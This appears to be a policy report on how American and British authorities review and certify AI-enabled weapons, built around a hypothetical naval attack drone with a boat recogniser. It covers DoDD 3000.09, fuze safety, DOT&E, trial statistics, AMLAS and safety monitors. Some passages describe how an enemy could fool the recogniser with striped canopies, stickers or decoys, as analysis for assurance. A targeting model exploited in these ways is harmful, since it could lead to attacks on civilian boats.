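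Most of the evidence is conventional, such as structural calculations, engine runs and flights that approach the limits gradually. The recogniser matters to these engineers if its output can move the control surfaces. A programme can reduce that concern by putting an ordinary autopilot between the recogniser and the control surfaces to block any command outside the cleared limits. As in British military aviation, the approval would then cover the dive but not whether the aircraft was diving at the right boat.

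### The three fuze and munition bodies

The Army Fuze Safety Review Board, formed in 1970, judges whether a fuze will keep its munition from exploding by accident. It covers the Army's non-nuclear munitions, from grenades and mines to missiles and uncrewed munitions. It reviews new designs, changes that affect fuze safety, and fuzes adapted from other services or foreign forces (Barth, 2026, *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes*). It has a chairman, an executive secretary, seven voting members from different Army commands and 13 expert advisers.

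The Navy's equivalent of the Army board is the Fuze and Initiation Systems Technical Review Panel, and the Air Force has the Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board. Since 2008, members of both have been able to attend the Army board's reviews, which makes it easier for the services to share a fuze. The Army board's approval often affects whether a NATO country will use a new Army fuze.

The board's chairman, Homesh Lalbahadur, started at Picatinny Arsenal in 1984, investigating malfunctions. He told Barth in March 2026 that electronics and software have replaced most of the mechanical parts in fuzes. Some of that software now uses AI to detect targets, and he said that keeping up with these changes is a constant challenge. He also thinks that members should not concentrate on one kind of technology. Lalbahadur hoped to retire this year, so a successor may have to deal with most of the AI.

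The location of the AI within the fuze matters a great deal. The military fuze design standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, released by different physical conditions. In the example, these might be the force of the launch catapult and several seconds of sustained airspeed. The standard also limits the chance of arming before the launch sequence to one in a million. A trained model that uses radar echoes to time the detonation operates after arming, so a designer can keep it out of the arming chain. The board can then judge that chain on its usual evidence.

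That separation is lost if the programme uses the recogniser's confidence to help decide when the warhead arms. A programme might want to do this for an aircraft that has to return to the ship when it finds nothing. The board would then need to show that a trained model meets a one-in-a-million requirement, which a test on a few thousand pictures can't do.

The Navy's fuze panel supports the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which examines the whole weapon and has a separate panel for software. The board is probably the American body best placed to notice that the control software can abort a dive after the warhead has armed.

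### Lawyers and cyber officials

Before the Navy buys a weapon, its lawyers check whether any treaty bans it, whether it is of a kind that causes needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to carry out such legal reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons as a matter of its own policy.

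The lawyers consider the intended use, so the programme has to describe it honestly. A recogniser that confuses fishing boats with attack boats might be acceptable in a closed military zone but not off a busy fishing port. A favourable review doesn't settle whether a particular attack is lawful, which remains the responsibility of the people who order it.

For cyber security, a designated authorising official decides whether the risk of connecting and running the system is acceptable, and if so issues an *authorisation to operate*. The official relies on a security plan, an assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. Authorisations often have conditions or an expiry date, and a narrower interim authorisation is available for tests. Since September 2025 the Pentagon has been moving towards a new scheme that relies more on continuous monitoring than on paperwork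 every few years.

For the example aircraft, this official would care about the radio link, the control station and its connection to the ship's network. The approval can also affect the software company, because a 2026 software instruction requires teams writing proprietary code to use only AI tools with formal cyber approval, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

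### Directive 3000.09 and who selects the target

Everything described so far applies to weapons with or without autonomy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) adds a review by senior officials for some weapons that select their own targets. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023.

The review depends on whether the weapon or a person selects the target, not on whether the software is a trained model. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can step in. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that an operator can switch to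 automatic when too many missiles are coming in. Its software is the older, predictable kind.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, rank them, show them to the operator and guide the weapon to the chosen one. As long as the sailor picks the boat, the example aircraft is semi-autonomous and the Navy could field it without a senior review.

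Small changes in the orders could make the aircraft autonomous. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, but a type of boat doesn't count as one. A sailor who sends the aircraft after three boats leaving a harbour has selected targets. If the sailor instead tells it to attack any boat of that type within 20 kilometres, the aircraft is autonomous, even with identical software. A fallback mode that lets the aircraft choose a boat itself after an enemy jams the radio link also makes it autonomous. It then loses the exemption, which covers only semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.

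Three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt as well:

- weapons that defend bases or platforms with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises and the targets are equipment ("materiel") rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, which could include some jammers

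So the Navy could need a senior review before sending the aircraft to hunt attack boats along a coast, but not before letting it pick its own targets when a swarm of them rushes the ship. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is new in the 2023 version. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend it. The article's reporter added that enemy tanks tend to have people inside, which is also true of attack boats.

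Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements. The services must test them realistically, give them controls that trained operators can readily understand, and have lawyers review them. The department's purchasing rules are also supposed to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

Designers of every weapon within the directive's scope, including exempt ones, must leave the people in charge able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapon uses force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this doesn't mean manual control, but people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for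 critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may well describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it, and a later administration could change the practice without changing the directive.

Like MIL-STD-882E, the directive leaves room for judgment about the risk that remains. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not getting the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

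### Two reviews and a waiver

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins at a milestone in the purchasing process for large programmes, and after a preliminary design review for others. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, however the service bought it, so calling it a prototype doesn't avoid the review. Laboratory work, experiments and exercises don't count as fielding.

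| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that it works with the real controls and training |
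| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Realistic plans exist | Testers have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require both reviews again.

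An Autonomous Weapon System Working Group supports these officials and can advise a service on whether a weapon needs the review. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the department's lawyers, its AI office, its operational test office and four parts of the Joint Staff. The services' fuze boards and airworthiness offices are not represented, so the group presumably relies on their paperwork, which may describe an earlier version of the control software.

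In "cases of urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The waiver covers only the two approvals, so the directive's requirements to test the weapon, follow MIL-STD-882E and get a legal review remain in force. Since late 2025, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* has also required the secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

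### How often the review has happened

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The last clear public answer came in 2022, before the update of Directive 3000.09, when Horowitz said much the same, as reported in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the update, a spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

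Zero reviews in a decade could mean that waivers took care of the difficult cases or that nothing qualified. The second explanation seems more likely for those years. The exemptions cover the autonomous weapons that navies and air defence units already had, and Horowitz noted in 2023 that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, which is where the most advanced uncrewed programmes then were. That explanation is less reassuring now, because programmes eventually leave the laboratory. The defence committees should know more than the public, since the law requires an annual report to them on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

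The 2023 rewrite has also drawn praise and criticism, and both fit its text. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security welcomed it because the old version told officials to get a review without explaining how. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it "not an adequate response", arguing that it helps the United States develop such weapons and does nothing to stop them spreading.

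### The presidential memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days (until 3 September) to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No updated version appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use.

The Pentagon may have finished an update to Directive 3000.09 without publishing it. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without an announcement. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. The law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so Congress would probably learn of an update before the public.

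The memorandum gives little idea of what should change in the directive. It orders officials to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and also to test AI rigorously and keep it controllable. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) contrasts this with accountability to external regulators. The pressure to shorten approvals extends beyond autonomy. Secretary Pete Hegseth's recent memo on counter-drone weapons also aims to reform lengthy approvals (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

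There's a fair amount of agreement that the directive needs work. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told senators in May that it "absolutely needs updating" because of new capabilities, enemy threats and lessons from the war with Iran, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). Republican Senator Joni Ernst worried that the department was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had foreseen. The administration had just asked for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from a budget of $225 million the year before. Annual reviews would suit a field that moves this fast. Department rules had otherwise required a review only every ten years.

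Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objects to how quickly the Pentagon is rewriting its autonomous weapons policy. In a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked whether anyone had analysed how the changes might endanger American troops. He argued that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases to US forces. An enemy could deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. His argument is good because it doesn't depend on reluctance to use autonomous weapons. It also applies to allies, who have to decide whether to let these weapons fly from their airfields.

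A drawback of annual revision is that a programme could pass the review for formal development under one version and face the review for fielding under another, since developing a weapon often takes several years. Changing the definitions is most likely to cause trouble, because they determine who needs a review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and leaving the basic scheme alone.

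Congress may write the scheme into law. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would codify the senior review. It would also require a way for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms, records of how each weapon selects targets, and a central store of data on failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-November the House had passed its bill, but the full Senate had not taken up its own (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Defense Readout*). Staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027.

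### Operational testing and the cuts to DOT&E

Operational testers check whether ordinary crews can use a weapon successfully in realistic conditions. Each service has its own organisation for this, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. Congress created the post in 1983 because it doubted that the services would report bad news about weapons they wanted. The director reports to the secretary and to Congress, approves the operational test plans of major programmes, and judges whether the tests were adequate. The director can't veto a weapon, but an unfavourable report makes full production harder to justify.

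A cheap uncrewed aircraft might never come under DOT&E's oversight. In its report for fiscal year 2009, DOT&E explained that it chose smaller programmes to oversee for reasons such as strong interest from Congress, testing by more than one service, or a cost close to the threshold for a major programme. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing even for weapons that DOT&E doesn't oversee, so the Navy's own testers would have to do it.

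In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 46 people, roughly half its previous staff. The administration's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Hegseth said a review had found that the office did redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. His argument has some merit. The services already run the trials, and a second layer of experts can ask for more testing when a design is nearly finished and changes are expensive. One large test at the end of development is also a poor fit for software that engineers update every few weeks.

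Senator Jack Reed and other critics answered that the remaining staff would be too few to oversee the programmes that need oversight. Service testers work for the service that wants the weapon, and their commanders' budgets and careers are tied to it. An independent check is more useful for trained models, because their worst errors tend to appear in conditions the developers didn't think of. For example, an outside tester is more likely to ask how the recogniser handles a tall-masted fishing boat at dusk.

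Directive 3000.09 also requires the office to set standards for collecting data on weapons in service and to specify which changes in their behaviour need new tests. Nobody has publicly explained how 46 people will do that across a growing number of autonomous weapons. The Senate bill would nonetheless require the office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

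The public also sees less of the office's findings than it used to. DOT&E has long put some results in classified reports, and in recent years it has produced a restricted edition of its annual report as well as a public one. The case for secrecy is unusually strong for a trained model, because describing the conditions in which a recogniser fails also shows an adversary how to fool it. But the restrictions keep the same information from outside engineers, allied regulators without access, and sailors on other ships who might need to know that the recogniser is unreliable in fog. DOT&E could publish how many serious faults the testers found, and how many remained when the system was fielded, without describing them.

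## What evidence can a trained model give a safety authority?

Safety authorities learned to judge software that engineers had written line by line. A team writes down what the system must do, turns that into requirements for the software, and breaks those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. At each step it records which item came from which. Testers check every requirement and measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code may do something nobody asked for.

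Suppose the example aircraft's autopilot must keep it above 50 metres until the sailor orders an attack. An inspector can find the lines of code that compare the altitude with 50, look at the tests at 49, 50 and 51 metres, and confirm that no other part of the program overrides the rule. The inspector can't trace "do not mark fishing boats" to lines of code in this way. Nobody can write the low-level requirement, because nobody can describe a fishing boat as a rule about pixels, which is why the navy needs a trained model for this task.

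Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, doesn't help either. An ordinary program branches, so one test runs only some of its code. Most recognisers are neural networks, which do much the same arithmetic on every picture. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which all want certification to become easier, but the point is hard to dispute.

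The model on the aircraft may also differ from the one developers trained. Developers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, for example by storing its weights less precisely, which can make it less accurate. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) address this in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* by repeating the checks on the hardware that will be used.

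### What takes the place of the missing link

Without low-level requirements, a developer has to argue from the training data, from measured performance, and from tests on pictures that the developers never saw. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out four properties that a team should specify for its data. For the recogniser they might look like this:

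- relevance: pictures of the sea from the camera that the aircraft will carry, at heights of 200 to 800 metres
- completeness: every listed type of boat, in every kind of light and sea that the aircraft may meet
- accuracy: correct labels, including for boats half hidden behind a wave
- balance: enough tall-masted fishing boats to learn from, even if they are rare

Mistakes in the data are easy to miss. In a study of eye scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements over the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. The reported results for another model, which predicts kidney failure, were excellent, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men.

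The team then sets performance targets for errors that matter to safety. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because marking a fishing boat and missing an attack boat have very different consequences. If the developers raise the confidence threshold for marking a boat, the recogniser will mark fewer fishing boats but miss more attack boats.

Finally, someone checks whether the model meets its targets on verification data, which the developers must not see. If they learn that ten pictures of tall-masted boats cause errors, they can train the model on those ten until it passes, and it may still fail on other pictures of such boats. The developers use their own test data for everyday work, and the verification data is used only when they think the model is ready.

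### How many trials are enough?

The arithmetic is simplest for a test with no failures. If the recogniser wrongly marks a fraction *p* of the fishing boats it meets, the chance that it gets one boat right is 1 − *p*. The chance that it gets *n* boats right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as long as the trials are independent. Testers want this chance to be small, so that a recogniser as bad as *p* would probably have given itself away. For a confidence level *C*, they need (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − *C*, which gives:

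*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The 95% means that a recogniser with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 2,995 trials without an error. It doesn't mean that this recogniser has a 95% chance of being good enough. If the testers see one failure, they need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. If they retrain the model to remove the failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

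The last row shows the American fuze standard's limit on early arming. At 100 trials a day, it would take 82 years to show by testing alone that a system meets this limit. For conventional fuzes, engineers show this by analysing separate parts that would all have to fail for the fuze to arm early, but a trained model has few such parts.

Independent trials are also harder to obtain than they seem. Two minutes of video at 25 frames a second gives 3,000 pictures, but if they all show one boat on one afternoon, they test the recogniser on only one boat. Each trial should be a separate encounter with a different boat, preferably on a different day.

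A system can also have a low failure rate overall but a high one in particular conditions. Suppose that only ten of the 2,995 trials took place in fog at dusk. If none of those ten failed, the same formula rules out only failure rates above about 26% in those conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which make 16,856 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for every combination would take about 50 million trials. They accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and ask the team to explain why the gaps are acceptable.

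Someone still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Dong and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), combine hazard studies with fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine to cause an accident, to assign probabilities to the trained part's failures. For the example aircraft, the fault tree should include the sailor. If the recogniser wrongly marks 1 fishing boat in 1,000 and the sailor misses 1 wrong mark in 20, the aircraft would attack 1 fishing boat in 20,000. This assumes that the sailor is as likely to miss a wrong mark on a difficult boat as on an ordinary one, which is doubtful, since a boat that fools the recogniser may well fool a person too.

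### When the trials do not resemble real use

The formula applies to real use only if the trials are a fair sample of it. For example, a recogniser might wrongly mark 1 fishing boat in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 50 in haze. If 5% of the trials take place in haze, its overall error rate in the trials is about 1 in 900. If the navy then sends it to a coast where half the days are hazy, the same model's error rate rises to about 1 in 100.

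Hawkins and colleagues want a separate team to try to make the model fail on difficult pictures, which is a good way to find faults. But a failure rate measured mostly on difficult pictures isn't the rate the navy will see in service. A programme probably also needs a test on pictures typical of service, and it should never pool the two sets of results.

No number of random trials can protect against an enemy, because an enemy doesn't pick boats at random. If a striped canopy fools the recogniser and only 1 boat in 10,000 has one, random trials will rarely reveal the error. An enemy who finds out can put striped canopies on every attack boat, which makes the rare error nearly certain. The enemy might also try to get fishing boats marked as targets so that the navy kills civilians.

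Testers can hire people to attack the model, but this produces only a list of the weaknesses one team found in the weeks it had, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from that. Researchers can also prove some properties of a model mathematically. They have done this for a neural network that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions, proving, for example, that its alerts are consistent. For models that process images, they can prove that a small change to the pixels won't alter the answer, but Hawkins and colleagues observe that users can learn little from this about how the model will cope with rain.

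Regulators disagree about how much weight to put on testing the finished model. European and American committees have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, which describes a development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the standard focuses too much on the process and too little on the deployed model. The FAA wants measurements such as the expected error, the confidence in it, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The Military Aviation Authority puts less weight on testing. It considers testing in all foreseeable conditions infeasible and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". Both positions have merit, because testing is needed to estimate a failure rate but covers only the conditions that somebody thought to sample.

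### The Military Aviation Authority's two notices

Because neither kind of evidence is enough, the British regulator wants designers to depend on the model as little as they can. Its October 2025 notice treats AI like any other way of building a system, so the team must produce enough evidence of the right kind. The regulator identifies the low-level requirements as the problem and says it can't yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", meaning a design in which the model's mistakes do less harm.

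This is why the regulator recommends safety monitors. Since a monitor is conventional software, engineers can trace and test it with conventional methods. On the example aircraft, a monitor could keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, forbid any dive within five kilometres of the ship, and block dives that are too steep. These rules work without recognising fishing boats, so they would not stop an attack on one in the middle of the permitted area.

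A monitor can also reduce the amount of testing needed if it has another way to check the target. Suppose a radar measures each boat's length, and the monitor blocks attacks on boats of the wrong size but lets through 1 fishing boat in 100. If the recogniser mistakes 1 fishing boat in 1,000 for an attack boat, and the two errors are unrelated, both will fail on 1 fishing boat in 100,000. Testing the recogniser and monitor separately takes 2,995 and 299 trials, whereas testing them as a single system takes about 300,000. Each separate figure holds with 95% confidence, so the two together hold with at least 90%. This reduction in testing depends on the errors being unrelated, which the team would have to justify, because fishing boats the size of attack boats may also be the ones that look like them.

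When a model replaces a person or older software, the regulator suggests a target of "globally at least equivalent" performance. Applying this target requires knowing how well the person or older software performed. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a model and eight eye specialists graded the same scans. The model classified 13 urgent cases as routine, while one of the specialists did so 20 times. They warn that people's performance can vary considerably, so the result depends partly on who the model is compared with. Few navies will have figures like these for their lookouts. The word "globally" also seems to allow a recogniser that is better than sailors at noon but worse at dusk.

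The regulator doesn't publish the review items that settle how to assure AI in certified aircraft, but an American civil case illustrates what one might contain. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, and chose it as a trial because a bad suggestion does little harm. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and the conditions for its use, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules. A drawback of agreeing evidence case by case is that two programmes with similar recognisers could produce quite different evidence.

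The 2025 notice replaced the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), and the differences show how the regulator's thinking developed:

| | February 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety-critical systems with a direct influence on flight | Safety-related systems that influence flight, and air traffic equipment |
| Main difficulty | AI is "inherently non-deterministic" | Low-level requirements and how to verify them |
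| Advice on design | Reliability, robustness and fail-safe modes | Fixed models, safety monitors and a defined operational design domain |
| Where no standard fits | Rigorous trials, testing and evaluation | Testing and analysis, plus continued monitoring for evidence against safety |
| Future standards | The regulator would issue aviation standards "in due course" | Outside guidance, including AMLAS and European civil aviation papers |

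The newer account of the difficulty is better. A fixed model normally gives the same answer to the same picture, and Bezzecchi and colleagues object to calling such models random or unpredictable. But two pictures that look alike to a person can get different answers. The regulator seems to have dropped its promise of a full set of standards, perhaps because the field was moving too fast, and now offers further guidance as needed.

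### Why adaptive systems are harder

All the evidence so far applies to one particular set of weights. Suppose the recogniser adjusted its weights after every flight, using the marks that sailors had rejected. After 100 flights, the aircraft would be carrying a model that nobody had tested. A ship with 20 such aircraft might have 20 different recognisers, and the sailors couldn't assume that what they had learned about one applied to another. An enemy could also make the model less accurate by sending decoys past the aircraft.

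There is a serious case for letting a system adapt in war. If the enemy repaints its boats every week, a fixed recogniser soon goes out of date, which can also be dangerous. The Military Aviation Authority doesn't ban adaptive systems. For uncrewed aircraft that don't need full certification, it expects an "assurance deficit", which designers might cover with manual overrides, kill switches and conventional safety nets. A radio kill switch is of limited use if the enemy can jam the aircraft's link, so the limits would have to be on board. The cautious alternative is to keep releasing retrained fixed versions, which raises the question of how much of the evidence for one version applies to the next.

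A model trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from labelled examples. It isn't necessarily adaptive, because developers can stop it from changing after training. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) uses the example of a delivery vehicle to explain why this kind of training still complicates the evidence. The designers' choice of reward affects which situations the model explores during training, so they can't specify the data first and the training afterwards. The paper leaves this overlap between data and training to future work, along with the problem of gathering evidence when training takes place in simulation.

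### AMLAS, step by step

The Military Aviation Authority points applicants to AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at York for building a safety case around a trained model. AMLAS has six stages, which a team may repeat several times.

| Stage | What the team does for the recogniser | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Works out how the recogniser could contribute to an accident, given the sailor, the radar and the ship around it | How much the sailor's check is worth |
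| 2. Requirements | Turns "do not endanger civilian boats" into error rates and conditions | Whether meeting the numbers would make the aircraft safe |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the development, test and verification pictures | Which gaps in the data are harmless |
| 4. Learning | Trains several models, picks one and records why | Which mix of errors is best |
| 5. Verification | Has a separate team test the model on the hidden pictures, or prove things about it | How independent that team must be, and how much testing is enough |
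| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests the whole system, predicts likely errors and monitors the assumptions in use | Whether the test scenarios are realistic, and how the system should respond to an error |

At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument template that links a main claim to the evidence for it. For example, the claim that the pictures are good enough rests on the claims that the data requirements are right and that the pictures meet them. The team must write a justification wherever the argument depends on opinion. A reviewer who doubts that 200 pictures of haze are enough can go straight to the team's justification for that number.

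The level of risk that the navy accepts has to come from the safety work on the whole system, because AMLAS doesn't set it. AMLAS also assumes that the engineers doing that work found all the important hazards, which can be wrong. When researchers applied AMLAS to a decision aid for prostate cancer, clinical use revealed hazards that they had missed at the design stage, and they had to go back to the first stage of AMLAS. For example, the model could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, as Paterson and colleagues describe.

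At least one independent team has used AMLAS. Borg and colleagues built a full safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) and counted 34 separate pieces of evidence, which would be a lot to produce for a cheap drone. Hawkins and colleagues have themselves applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, and Festor and colleagues have applied it to a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis. These examples show that people can follow the method, but nobody seems to have measured whether systems built with it have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues list open questions, including how to set precise safety measures for a model and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. Those judgements are made in stages 2 and 3, and the rest of the method depends on them.

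### A claims-based framework for the Pentagon

AMLAS deals only with the trained component. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked in the US Department of Defense's AI office, proposed a broader scheme for the department in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. The department already had official documents on testing, including *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) for operational tests and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for tests during development. The framework focuses more on how a programme combines its test results with other evidence.

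In their scheme, the top claim is that the system will do its job, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service. The programme breaks this down into smaller claims about safety, security, law and performance, and finds evidence for each. The work has three phases:

1. To prepare, the programme describes the need and the system, lists concerns specific to AI, writes the claims, and agrees what evidence will support them and who will review it.
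2. To establish assurance, it plans and runs tests, analyses the results, fixes problems and checks the fixes. It repeats this until reviewers accept the argument for the top claim.
3. To maintain assurance, it monitors the system in use, controls which versions are in service, investigates incidents, and reassesses the system at intervals and after major changes.

The best argument for the scheme concerns faults that separate specialist teams miss. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a security team that tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board that confirms its mechanical parts are reliable. Both do their jobs properly, but neither checks whether a specially designed sticker in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. A claim such as "a manipulated image cannot cause a dangerous manoeuvre" would make somebody responsible for the whole chain from image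 to movement.

The paper also predicts that the framework will save time, because developers now rerun tests and write slightly different reports for each office. This is plausible, but the paper does not include a trial of the framework.

The framework leaves even more to judgement than AMLAS. It sets no acceptable level of performance or risk, and doesn't prescribe test methods or say who should do what. Kapusta and colleagues left these open so that programmes could fit existing standards into the framework, and they admit that it needs more detail before anyone can use it. As it stands, a careless programme could write weak claims, support them fully and call the system assured. The two methods might work best together, with an AMLAS safety case as the evidence for the claims about the recogniser.

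### Research on military aircraft, weapons and software

Most of this work began with civilian systems. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) discusses a review in which Silva Neto and colleagues started with 5,090 publications on the safety of AI, kept 329, and found no unified framework. Much of that literature was about self-driving cars, so it is a weak basis for judging aircraft and a weaker one for judging weapons.

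Capdevila Llompart's master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (2023), applied the European civil guidance to a military system that uses cameras and a neural network to guide a tanker aircraft's refuelling boom. She analysed the gaps and proposed a NATO standard to fill them. She argued that civil efforts were ahead of military ones, and that military aircraft bring problems that airliners don't have, such as identifying targets, integrating weapons and evading attack.

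The civil rules also exclude the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, European regulators would initially accept no machine learning at levels A or B, and the first version of the joint standard, due in mid-2026, was to cover only C and D. A recogniser that flew the aircraft directly could easily be graded A or B, whereas one whose output was checked by a monitor might not.

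*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, proposes an extra approval for lethal autonomous weapons, for being "safe to operate itself safely". The Royal Navy approves a machine and its operator separately, as road authorities inspect cars and test drivers. A weapon that makes its own decisions is both machine and operator, but equipment specialists don't normally assess judgement, and specialists in training people can't assess a model's training data.

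One paper proposes granting only interim approval at first, then full approval after long satisfactory use, with the navy able to withdraw full approval at any time. This suits a patrol boat that navigates itself every day. It works less well for a weapon, because a navy may fire very few in peacetime, and 30 successful attacks can't rule out failure rates below about 1 in 10. Interviews for the paper with 20 people from the ministry and industry found that most confused automated systems with autonomous ones. The paper concluded that buying widespread autonomy was not yet viable, and that programmes should first ask whether they need it. That is a useful question, though the answer may change faster than the approval process.

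Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes work at the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command. The office found seven points of concern in a model's life, from identifying hazards in the data to feeding experience in service back into the risk assessment. One is pruning, in which developers remove parts of a model to make it smaller. The office wants limits on pruning because it might damage the model's handling of rare cases even when it barely affects average accuracy.

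The office also uses a method called system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. The analysts take each command and ask whether it could cause harm in any of four ways. For the command to abort a dive, the questions would be:

- Could it be dangerous not to abort? Yes, if the target is a fishing boat.
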